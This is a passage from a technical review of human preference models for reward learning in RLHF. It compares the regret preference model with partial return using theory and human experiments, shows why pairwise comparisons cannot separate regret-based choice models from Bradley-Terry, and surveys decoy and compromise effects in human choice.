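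The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a task without randomness, because V*(start) is then the same for both segments and V*(end) is zero. The usual comparison of two complete answers to one prompt meets these conditions if the conversation stops there, but a comparison of two unfinished conversations does not. In an unfinished conversation, a clarifying question may have little immediate value but lead to a much better answer later. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to unfinished chains of thought.

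### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose developers had unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments of some length, made by people who followed the assumed preference model exactly. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if every reward that best fits this data has the same optimal policies as the reward those people had in mind.

The regret preference model is provably identifiable. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the comparisons rank the optimal segments highest. Since the data cover every segment, these top-ranked segments contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same segments highest, so it must make the same actions optimal. The proof requires only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly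 when the regrets are equal, so it holds with or without noise.

Partial return can fail this test when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But people who always choose the higher partial return rank a winning gamble first, the safe action second and a losing gamble third, whether the prize is 11 or 9. No algorithm could learn from these comparisons whether to gamble. People who follow the regret preference model give the gamble the same rank whether it won or lost, above the safe action if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

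This failure occurs only if people never make mistakes. With logistic noise, they would choose the safe action over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. In principle, one could therefore infer the size of the prize from how often people make mistakes. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely on this, because it requires human errors to have exactly the assumed form.

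In simulated grid tasks with gambles, each model learned from 3,000 comparisons that it had generated itself. When the gambles could win 100 or lose 1,000, the partial return model led to near-optimal behavior in all ten tasks if the comparisons were noisy, and in none if they were noiseless. When the gambles could win 1,000 or lose 50, it failed in all ten tasks with or without noise. The regret preference model led to near-optimal behavior in every task under all of these conditions.

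Noise doesn't help identify a constant added to every reward, because the constant cancels between segments of the same length, just as it does between two answers to one prompt. But the constant can change the best behavior in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. In the grid where each step has a reward of -1, adding 2 makes the reward +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of equally long segments can't distinguish these two reward functions under partial return, but they can under the regret preference model because the constant changes which segments are optimal.

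When segments are a single step long, choices based on partial return also carry no information about the discount factor γ, the number by which an agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now or wait one step for a reward of 10. Waiting is better if γ is 0.9, since 0.9 × 10 is 9, but worse if γ is 0.4. The first step yields 5 if the agent takes the immediate reward and 0 if it waits, so people who judge by partial return prefer the immediate reward in both cases. People who judge by regret would prefer waiting in the first case and the immediate reward in the second. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use segments of one step.

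### What people preferred in a delivery game

The theorem applies to ideal data and doesn't establish how people actually choose. To find out, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Participants learned these rules as dollar amounts, practiced driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long.

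The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension survey and another 35 who preferred a clip with a sheep collision to one without. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The researchers gave each model the true rewards, fitted only an overall scale, and tested the scaled model on held-out comparisons.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
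|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret preference model predicted choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them very well. The weighted mix estimates separate weights for partial return, the value of the end state and the value of the start state. Relative to a weight of 1 on partial return, the weights were 0.94 for the end state and −0.53 for the start state. They would be 1 and −1 under the regret preference model, and both would be 0 under partial return. People therefore gave the value of the van's final position almost as much weight as the regret preference model implies, but gave the value of its starting position only about half as much as the model implies.

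Some features of the study may have favored regret. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, which helps tell the models apart but probably exaggerates the difference on ordinary clips. They also told participants that the goal was to maximize the van's financial outcome, which may have encouraged them to think past the end of the clip. And the experiment covered a single small map, with rewards that the researchers had taught participants. They had to teach the rewards to be able to calculate regret, but human values aren't normally specified as numbers.

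The same research group later obtained similar results with new participants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, collected comparisons from four control groups in grid games without randomness. The rule "choose the clip with lower regret" predicted between 56% and 73% of their choices, while "choose the clip with higher partial return" predicted between 49% and 60%. Regret did better in every group. If anything, the introductory lessons should have favored partial return in three of the groups, because they displayed the running score, which is the partial return, and didn't teach regret.

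Some later simulations have avoided partial return for this reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates artificial preferences between whole trajectories instead of short segments, even though this makes it harder to learn which step deserved the credit.

### From comparisons to driving

Predicting choices more accurately helps developers mainly if it leads to better behavior. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward under each model, computed the best policy for that reward, and scored the policy by the true rewards. On their scale, random driving scores 0, perfect driving scores 1, and any score above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

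The human comparisons were split into equal parts, and a reward was learned from each part under both the regret and partial return preference models. With about 180 or more comparisons per part, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. Its practical advantage on this map was therefore that it needed fewer comparisons.

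The gap was much larger before the researchers collected extra data to help partial return. They gathered 1,437 of the comparisons in a first round, where the two segments in each pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. From these alone, partial return produced a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. Partial return did so poorly because comparisons between equally long segments can't determine the constant in the reward. In a second round, the researchers added pairs in which one segment ended early, and fixed the reward after the end of a trip at zero. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought partial return's score back to −12.7.

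The main comparison therefore gives partial return an advantage, because it includes data chosen to repair a known weakness. Developers who keep the standard model can also avoid the worst failure by collecting suitable pairs, although this repair assumes that people see the time after a task ends as worth nothing.

Knox and colleagues also generated 100 random delivery tasks and used each model to label its own training data. The table gives the number of tasks in which each model led to near-optimal behavior.

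| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

These numbers indicate how well each model would work if people followed it perfectly. The advantage of regret also depended on segment length. In a smaller simulation with 20 moves per segment, the two models performed about equally well, presumably because a longer segment contains more of the consequences of its actions.

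When the researchers trained each model on the other's labels, the partial return model performed better on regret-based labels than the regret model did on labels based on partial return. One reason is that fitting partial return to regret-based choices recovers the optimal advantage, which can serve as a reward, as Knox and colleagues showed in 2023. A developer who isn't sure how people choose has some reason to keep the partial return model, which is simpler.

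The regret preference model is also harder to fit. Each time the algorithm adjusts the reward, the best behavior may change, which changes V* and Q*. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again at each step by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating V* from whichever did best under the current reward. This was manageable because their reward was a weighted sum of six features. Even so, the training loss rose and fell in cycles, and they kept the reward from the point where the loss was lowest. They argue that researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations faced the same difficulty and made great progress on it. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret preference model assumes knowledge of how actions change the state, and proposes a model between regret and partial return that requires less of this knowledge.

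### Raters who misjudge what is best

The regret preference model assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior, or at least tell which of two segments falls further short of it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route usually wasn't, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return. But people who get the facts of a task wrong can mislead the algorithm about what they want.

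Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example in which a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. One segment takes a single step to the left edge, and the other takes two steps toward the treasure. Suppose a woman choosing between them wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. She will prefer the step to the left. An algorithm that assumes she judges by regret and understands how the grid works will wrongly infer that there is something valuable at the left edge, because it doesn't account for her false belief.

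Their alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, the partial return plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

If V is correct, the task has no randomness, and the two segments start in the same place, this is the same as negative regret apart from a constant that cancels. During fitting, the regret preference model derives V from the reward and the true rules of the task, whereas the bootstrapped model learns V separately from the comparisons. In the example, the bootstrapped model could attribute the woman's choice to a high V at the left edge and leave the reward at the treasure.

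Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if the person's preferences over complete futures follow some reward and the person compares segments by imagining a future after each one, according to fixed beliefs that may be wrong. These beliefs must also imply that the effects of a segment wear off in the long run, so the person cannot believe that one wrong turn could leave the robot stuck forever. Under these conditions, whenever a reward and V together fit all the comparisons, the reward expresses the person's real goals. The bootstrapped model is also more robust than its rivals. If people actually judge by partial return, it still recovers a suitable reward, because V can be zero.

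A rater may also understand the task fully but have doubts about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, and the regret preference model assumes that raters have such a driver in mind. If raters choose the cliff road and training produces a slightly clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

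Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under whatever policy the rater expects the agent to follow. In their human study, influencing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed which segments they preferred, so raters don't always imagine perfect behavior. In simulations, the trained agent usually did best when the rater's beliefs were close to an ideal based on what the agent could achieve after training. It often did worse when the rater assumed it was perfect. The study counts against the regret preference model's benchmark of optimal behavior, but supports the broader idea that people judge a segment partly by what they expect to happen next.

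### Good decisions and good luck

The model also assumes that people judge decisions and ignore luck, so that a foolish bet that wins still counts as foolish. The delivery experiment couldn't test this because the game had no randomness. A good decision always led to a good position, so regret may have fit better only because people care where the van ends up.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared regret with the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V*(end) minus V*(start). Without randomness, this change equals negative regret, so they added tunnels to the game to separate the two. A van that enters a tunnel comes out at one chosen at random, so a sensible decision can end badly. The change in expected return then depends partly on luck.

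Ten people compared clips without any attempt to influence their choices. Regret predicted 65.9% of those choices, and the change in expected return predicted 67.8%. The sample is far too small to establish that luck matters, but the result does not support the claim that people ignore it. The evidence for the regret preference model is therefore stronger for its claim that future prospects matter than for its claim that people judge decisions rather than outcomes.

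### Teaching people to follow a model

Developers could also change how people choose, instead of looking for a model that fits their existing choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this without changing the rewards participants had learned. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the target model in the control group and in the group the researchers tried to influence.

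| Method | Target model | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each clip | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people to use it | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change only the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
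| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first method, about 40 people per group saw each clip's partial return or regret, with no instruction to use it. Agreement rose by about 27 percentage points for partial return and 20 for regret. Developers couldn't display these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the reward they are trying to learn.

The training experiment had ten people per group. Participants learned to calculate either regret or partial return, practiced on pairs of clips with feedback, and were told which considerations to ignore. The researchers then asked them which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", so participants were doing arithmetic as much as expressing a preference. The regret group also reported agreeing with its rule more often, averaging 6.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the partial return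 group.

In a more realistic version, people learned the rule in the delivery game and were then tested in a space game with different rewards. People trained in partial return carried the rule over, but people trained in regret did no better than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause. The regret group found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation, although they again agreed with the rule more. The researchers suggest teaching regret as an intuition rather than a calculation, since the control groups were already close to it without training.

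Changing the question is by far the easiest method to apply. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". With nine people per group, asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In the game with tunnels, the decision-making question lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, also not a significant change.

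The exclusions make the small experiments harder to interpret. In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game, which could explain some of the higher agreement. In the experiment on questions, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people.

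In most of these experiments, the influenced comparisons led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did. The main exception was training in partial return, which made people follow the model more closely but led to poor policies. The researchers had mostly used random clips of equal length, so the comparisons again contained too little information about the constant, however closely people followed the model. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons with early endings, the policies improved.

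Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of comparisons under different instructions. Raters who judge outcomes could show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and raters who judge decisions could show that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn both facts if the data recorded which instructions each group received.

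## Whether pairwise comparisons can tell the models apart

Most reward-modeling datasets contain choices between two answers. For such choices, Chorus's random regret minimization makes exactly the same predictions as a Bradley-Terry model, so no amount of this data could show which model is right. Knox and colleagues define regret differently, but their model also matches the standard one when raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt. To tell the models apart, researchers need choices among three or more answers, comparisons of unfinished behavior, or independent knowledge of what raters value.

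### Attribute-level regret with two options

Suppose a rater compares answers i and j, and let z be j's weighted lead over i on one attribute (negative if i is ahead). In the 2010 model, this attribute adds ln(1 + e^z) to i's regret and ln(1 + e^−z) to j's. Since 1 + e^z equals e^z × (1 + e^−z), taking logarithms gives

ln(1 + e^z) − ln(1 + e^−z) = z

The difference in regret, summed over all the attributes, equals the difference between the two answers' weighted sums. The logistic formula then gives the same probability as a Bradley-Terry model with a linear score. Chorus proved this in an appendix to his 2010 paper, and for the same reason he excluded choices between only two trips from his car and train data.

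In the ibuprofen example, with weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on brevity, the long answer has a regret of 2.63 and the short answer 3.13. Their weighted sums, 10.5 and 10, also differ by 0.5, so both models predict that the rater picks the long answer 62% of the time.

With two options, falling behind still raises regret more than being ahead by the same amount lowers it. But one answer's shortfall is the other's lead, so the bend in the regret curve adds the same amount to both regrets. A third option breaks this symmetry because each answer then has a different set of gaps to the others.

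The same cancellation occurs in the other versions that Gutiérrez Vargas and colleagues describe. The 2008 model counts only the worst comparison with a rival, but here there is only one rival, and max(0, z) − max(0, −z) is again z. Pure random regret minimization uses the same kinked function. In the scale-adjusted model of van Cranenburgh and colleagues, the difference is

μ ln(1 + e^(z/μ)) − μ ln(1 + e^(−z/μ)) = μ × (z/μ) = z

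The parameter μ, which controls how strongly people avoid regret, disappears in pairwise comparisons, so we can't tell from pairwise data whether raters avoid regret strongly or not at all.

A neural network trained under Bradley-Terry can learn a weighted sum of attributes as its score, so the standard regret models can't fit pairwise data better than the best neural score. With little data, a regret model based on a few well-chosen attributes might still predict new comparisons better than a large network. But a linear Bradley-Terry model with the same attributes would predict them equally well, so the advantage would come from the choice of attributes.

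### Intermediate regret weights

Chorus's generalized model, which replaces the 1 inside the logarithm with a regret weight γ, is an exception. The difference in regret on one attribute becomes

g(z) = ln(γ + e^z) − ln(γ + e^−z)

This equals 2z when γ is 0 and z when γ is 1. Both are linear in z, so the hybrid models that mix the regret and linear rules also reduce to linear Bradley-Terry on pairs. When γ is between 0 and 1, the slope is 2/(1 + γ) at a tie and falls toward 1 as the gap grows, so one lead of 6 points counts for less than two leads of 3.

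Psychologists call this an additive-difference model, because the person transforms the difference on each attribute and adds up the results. Such a model can produce cycles. Suppose γ is 0.1, all the weights are 1, and three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3 |

A leads B by 3 points on accuracy and on clarity, and trails by 6 on brevity. Since g(3) is 4.90 and g(6) is 8.28, A has a net advantage of about 1.5 and wins 82% of the time. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each 82% of the time. A linear Bradley-Terry model would predict even splits because each answer's scores add up to 9. The three probabilities add up to 2.47, above the triangle condition's limit of 2, so no random utility model could produce them either.

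These cycles need at least three attributes, or two attributes with different regret weights. If there are only two attributes and they have the same regret weight γ, the answer with the higher weighted sum wins more than half the time.

Real regret weights may not be so easy to detect. Among the Dutch commuters that Chorus surveyed, the share of the trip spent in traffic jams was the only attribute with an intermediate regret weight, and the estimate didn't differ significantly from 0.5. Even for that attribute, g departs from a straight line by less than 0.5% across the widest gap in the survey (10% of the trip against 40%). The fitted model would be practically indistinguishable from linear Bradley-Terry on pairs.

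### Two complete answers to one prompt

To see why the regret preference model also reduces to the standard one, suppose A and B are complete answers to the same prompt s, and the conversation ends after either one. Each answer's regret is V*(s), the reward of the best possible answer, minus its own reward. The difference is

regret(B) − regret(A) = [V*(s) − r(B)] − [V*(s) − r(A)] = r(A) − r(B)

If answer A is worth 7, answer B is worth 5 and the best possible answer is worth 10, then the regrets are 3 and 5. If the best possible answer were worth 20, the regrets would be 13 and 15. The regrets differ by 2 in both cases, so the rater picks A 88% of the time in either one. Comparisons of this kind therefore don't reveal how good the best possible answer is.

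The result is the same whether the whole response or each token counts as an action. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action and regard token-by-token generation as a way to make choosing a response manageable. If each token is an action, its effect is still certain, because it only extends the text. The values of the intermediate states then cancel, as they do in the grid examples.

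### Unfinished conversations and uncertain replies

How a conversation continues may depend on what the user says next. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a question about "football", which could refer to two different sports. Suppose half of users mean each sport, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and an extra turn subtracts 0.1. Guessing is then worth 0.5 on average, while asking which sport the user means and then answering correctly is worth 0.9.

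A rater might compare two finished conversations that started in the same place. In one, the language model guessed and happened to be right, for a return of 1. In the other, it asked first and then answered correctly, for a return of 0.9. The partial return model predicts a slight preference for the lucky guess. The regret model predicts a preference for asking, because guessing has a regret of 0.4 and asking has none. The predictions differ even though the conversations share a starting point and both have ended, because regret leaves out luck.

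The models can also make different predictions if raters see only the first reply, before a clarifying question has led to an answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question, which would be closer to judging by partial return. They propose that raters reply to the question, see the resulting answer, and then judge. In their experiments, labels produced this way improved the trained models' question answering by 4–5% on a standard accuracy measure. However, they simulated the users, so the gain isn't evidence about how human raters judge a single reply.

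Fitting a reward model to comparisons of first replies wouldn't show which choice model raters follow. Under partial return, raters compare the replies' immediate rewards, while under the regret preference model they compare the total rewards they can expect after each reply. Either way, the choice depends on one number per reply, and a neural network can learn either number from the conversation so far. Knox and colleagues note that the same training procedure works under both models and that only the meaning of its output differs.

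Telling the models apart therefore requires additional information. In the delivery game, people had this information because they were taught the rewards beforehand. Comparing segments that start in different states also helps, because the regret preference model predicts that raters will split evenly between any two flawless segments. If raters consistently preferred a perfect tax explanation to a perfect haiku, they would contradict that prediction, but partial return could explain their preference by giving the tax explanation a higher reward.

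Comparing partial solutions to a math problem may also tell the models apart. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes how a rater's preference between two incomplete solutions can reverse depending on how the rater expects them to continue. It also identifies a part of the reward that matters only for incomplete solutions. Suppose each state has a bonus, and each step earns the bonus of its starting state minus that of the next state. This doesn't change the best policy, and the bonuses cancel between two complete answers to the same prompt, but not between two partial solutions that stop in different states. The bonuses therefore change the partial return model's predictions for those partial solutions, but not the regret preference model's.

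### What pairs conceal about random utility

Pairwise comparisons can't always distinguish one random utility model from another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove this for the probit model, which lets the options' noise be correlated. For any probit model with three or more options, infinitely many other probit models predict the same probability for every pair.

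In the paraphrase puzzle, choices between any two options split evenly whether the noise in B and its copy is independent or almost identical, so only choices among all three options can distinguish the two cases.

Counting parameters also suggests why pairs are insufficient. Once the arbitrary zero and unit of utility are fixed, a probit model of three options has four free parameters, two for the average utilities and two for the variances and correlations, but the three pairs supply only three probabilities. With n options, the parameters outnumber the pairs by n − 2.

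Three options can be ranked in six ways, which gives five independent probabilities, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these determine the model. Raters don't have to give full rankings. Best-of-three choices and pairwise comparisons are enough together, because the probability of the ranking i, j, k is the probability that j beats k in a pair minus the probability that j is the best of the three. For longer lists, they solve each trio separately and then use the options that trios share to put all the trios on the same scale.

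Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs a number of rankings proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of options and ε is the largest error allowed in any parameter. Doubling the number of options or halving the error therefore requires about four times as much data. No method can improve much on this growth rate, because each pair of options has to appear together about 1/ε² times. The guarantee also includes a factor of 1/p^24, where p is the probability of the rarest ranking of any trio. Since p can't exceed 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10^18. The theorem therefore shows how the data requirement grows, but it doesn't give a practical sample size.

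In the experiments, each model used a person's ranking of four options to predict that person's choice between two others. The table gives the median accuracy on some of the datasets.

| Data | Logit | Probit fitted to pairs | Probit fitted to best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Simulated, random averages and correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
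| Sushi, with every person ranking every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings, described by embeddings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

The second row shows that pairs can contain some information about correlations when average utilities differ, but not enough to identify a single model. On real data, training the probit model on best-of-three choices instead of pairs improved it by about 1 to 5 points, but it never beat the ordinary logit by more than about 2 points. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average preferences in these datasets. Learning correlations may therefore add little to prediction when most people like the same things.

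Pairwise comparisons can also hide differences between raters. When raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who made each choice, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate how much reward differences vary between people. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result that identifying types of raters requires rankings of at least three answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines two other remedies, asking the same person again and letting people abstain. Each recovers distinctions that anonymous pairwise comparisons lose, and using both recovers more than either alone.

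### A study that would separate the models

Chorus said his 2010 results were hard to interpret partly because the data had not been collected to distinguish regret from utility. He recommended testing the models on menus with pronounced compromise options. A study of text could start with two answers, each better on a different quality, then add a third for which the models predict different choices.

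The table uses the two answers from the earlier decoy example, i (accuracy 1, brevity 2) and j (accuracy 2, brevity 1), with weights of 3. It shows what happens when the third answer is a reworded copy of i, the decoy from that example (1, 1.5) or the compromise k (1.5, 1.5). The 2010 regret model and the logit give the same probabilities for every pair of these answers. The random utility column assumes the same pairwise probabilities but allows correlated noise.

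| Third answer | Share to measure | Logit | Random utility with correlated noise | 2010 regret model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy of i | j | 33% | About 50% if the copies share their noise | 8% |
| Decoy | i | 45% | At most 50% | 62% |
| Compromise | k | 33% | At most 50% | 62% |

The 50% limits follow from regularity. For example, k wins half the time against i alone, so adding j can't raise k's share above 50%. The reworded copy is an especially severe test of the regret model, which predicts that j's share will drop from 50% to 8% because j now falls short of two identical rivals on brevity.

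The answers need to differ clearly. With weights of 1, the regret model predicts that the compromise will be chosen 37% of the time, compared with 33% for the logit. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take roughly 2,000 choices from pairs and 2,000 from trios, even if all the choices were independent. With weights of 3, a few hundred of each would be enough.

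The researchers would also need to know the answers' attributes. Writers could make an answer less accurate by adding a small error, or less concise by adding repetition. A separate group could then grade each answer on its own to check that the changes worked. Without this check, a supposed decoy might be better than its target in some way the researchers hadn't noticed.

Each rater should judge both the pair and the trio, in random order and with other prompts in between. If different people saw the pairs and the trios, a difference in their tastes could be mistaken for a context effect. Repeating some menus would show how often raters change their minds. Researchers could also tell half the raters that they would later see an expert's verdict on every answer, because Chorus expects regret to matter more when people will learn how the rejected options turned out.

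The final comparison should use the likelihood of held-out choices, from both new prompts and new raters. It should test the regret model against a logit with a neural score, a model with correlated noise, and one that lets tastes vary between people. It should also include elimination by aspects, although comparisons of overlapping pairs can already detect it. If the regret model beat only a linear logit, the result would have the same main weakness as the transport studies.

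Testing the regret preference model would require a separate experiment with unfinished conversations. Researchers could tell raters how often users mean each kind of football and how large the penalty is for an extra turn, then ask them to compare lucky guesses with clarifying questions. Varying those numbers would change the best decision without changing the conversations, so the two models would predict different changes in the raters' choices.

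### Existing datasets and the cost of splitting menus

The Community Alignment dataset comes fairly close to the first design. Its raters choose among four answers, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It also has a relatively large amount of data per rater. But its creators deliberately generated answers that differ from one another, whereas a decoy or a paraphrase must closely resemble one of the other answers.

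The answers in ordinary menus may also differ too little on the attribute researchers want to study. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the chosen and rejected answers were equally agreeable in 68% of the English comparisons in this dataset, so those comparisons would reveal little about regret over agreeableness.

That analysis split 3,144 four-way choices into 9,432 pairs by matching each winner with the three answers it beat. Splitting is convenient because standard reward-modeling code takes pairs as input, but it removes the evidence of context effects.

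Suppose 100 raters choose among i, j and the decoy, and 62 pick i, 26 pick j and 12 pick the decoy. Converting these choices into pairwise comparisons gives i 62 wins over j and j 26 wins over i. Another 100 raters see only i and j and split evenly. In the combined data, i wins 112 of its 188 comparisons with j, or about 60%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data would score i higher than j, although raters were evenly divided when they saw only those two answers.

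Splitting menu choices into pairs wouldn't bias the scores under the multinomial logit, because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that i and j have the same odds with or without the decoy. Splitting the data therefore assumes IIA, which the study needs to test. Recording the full menu with every choice would avoid this with almost no extra storage, and developers could still extract pairs when their training code needs them.

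## Whether human judgments of text show context effects

Many experiments have found that adding a third product can change which of two others shoppers choose. Far fewer have tested choices between texts, and the effect that marketing researchers know best seems to depend on products having numerical ratings. The effect of having several nearly identical answers on a menu probably matters more for reward modeling.

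### Three effects of a third answer

The long and short ibuprofen answers each have an advantage over the other. In a pair like this, where one answer is called the target and the other the competitor, a third answer can change the choice between them in three ways.

| Effect | Third answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Clearly worse than the target, but not clearly worse than the competitor | The target gains on the competitor |
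| Compromise | More extreme than the target, which becomes the middle option | The target gains on the competitor |
| Similarity | Much like the target and about as good | The target loses ground to the competitor |

In the earlier examples, the botched copy of an answer has an attraction effect and the paraphrase has a similarity effect. These effects work in opposite directions, so they may cancel out if the copy's mistake is subtle and some raters miss it. Chorus's random regret minimization can produce attraction and compromise effects but gets the similarity effect wrong.

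### Beer, televisions and batteries

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and televisions. Each option had two attributes. For example, one beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A third beer, at $1.80 with a rating of 40, was a decoy for the first because it cost the same but had lower quality.

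Adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. Decoys like the beer rated 40, which extended the range of the attribute on which the target was weak, raised the target's share by 13 points. A beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50 is also worse than the target, but decoys of that type added only 4 points. Students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time.

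Those averages compare different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the target's share fell from 56% to 53%, a much smaller difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier choices. A study that shows the same raters both a pair and a trio could underestimate context effects for the same reason.

*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) replicated the attraction effect with 372 students. A cheap beer got 31% of the choices when the only alternative was a better, more expensive one. Its share rose to 43% when the menu included a decoy for it and fell to 19% when the decoy was for the other beer.

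The same study established the compromise effect. Across 11 comparisons, a product's share of choices averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. A $299 television, for instance, got 23% when it wasn't the middle option and 48% when it was.

Simonson also tested options that students could read about but not choose. They chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the menu also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, only 40% did. Nobody could choose the third battery, so the difference can't be due to students choosing it over one of the others. A rater comparing two answers might also be influenced by a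 third answer seen a few minutes earlier, even though the dataset would record only the pair.

Simonson's explanation is that people look for reasons when they can't decide. Someone torn between two beers can point out that one of them is plainly better than the decoy. To test this, he told half the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger in this group. The compromise effect was also stronger under these conditions in a pilot study, but did not differ significantly in the main study. Asking raters to write a reason for each choice may therefore increase the attraction effect.

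### Numbers, pictures and words

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) argues that the attraction effect may be largely a product of experiments that describe options with numbers. It lists dozens of earlier papers, nearly all of which described every attribute numerically. A shopper buying a television, by contrast, judges picture quality by looking at the screen, not by reading a numerical rating.

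Experiments have compared people's choices when the same options were shown in two formats. In one, 507 people chose between gambles, with the probability of winning shown as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, 240 people chose between televisions, with picture quality shown as a rating or as a photograph.

| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
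|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The decoy helped the target only when people saw numbers. The drop for televisions shown as photographs was not quite statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with about 4,000 web users.

The pattern held across their other experiments. When options consisted only of numbers, four of five comparisons showed a significant attraction effect. When a picture or description accompanied the numbers, two of five did. In the remaining 27 studies, people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or read a description of it. None of these studies showed the effect, and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

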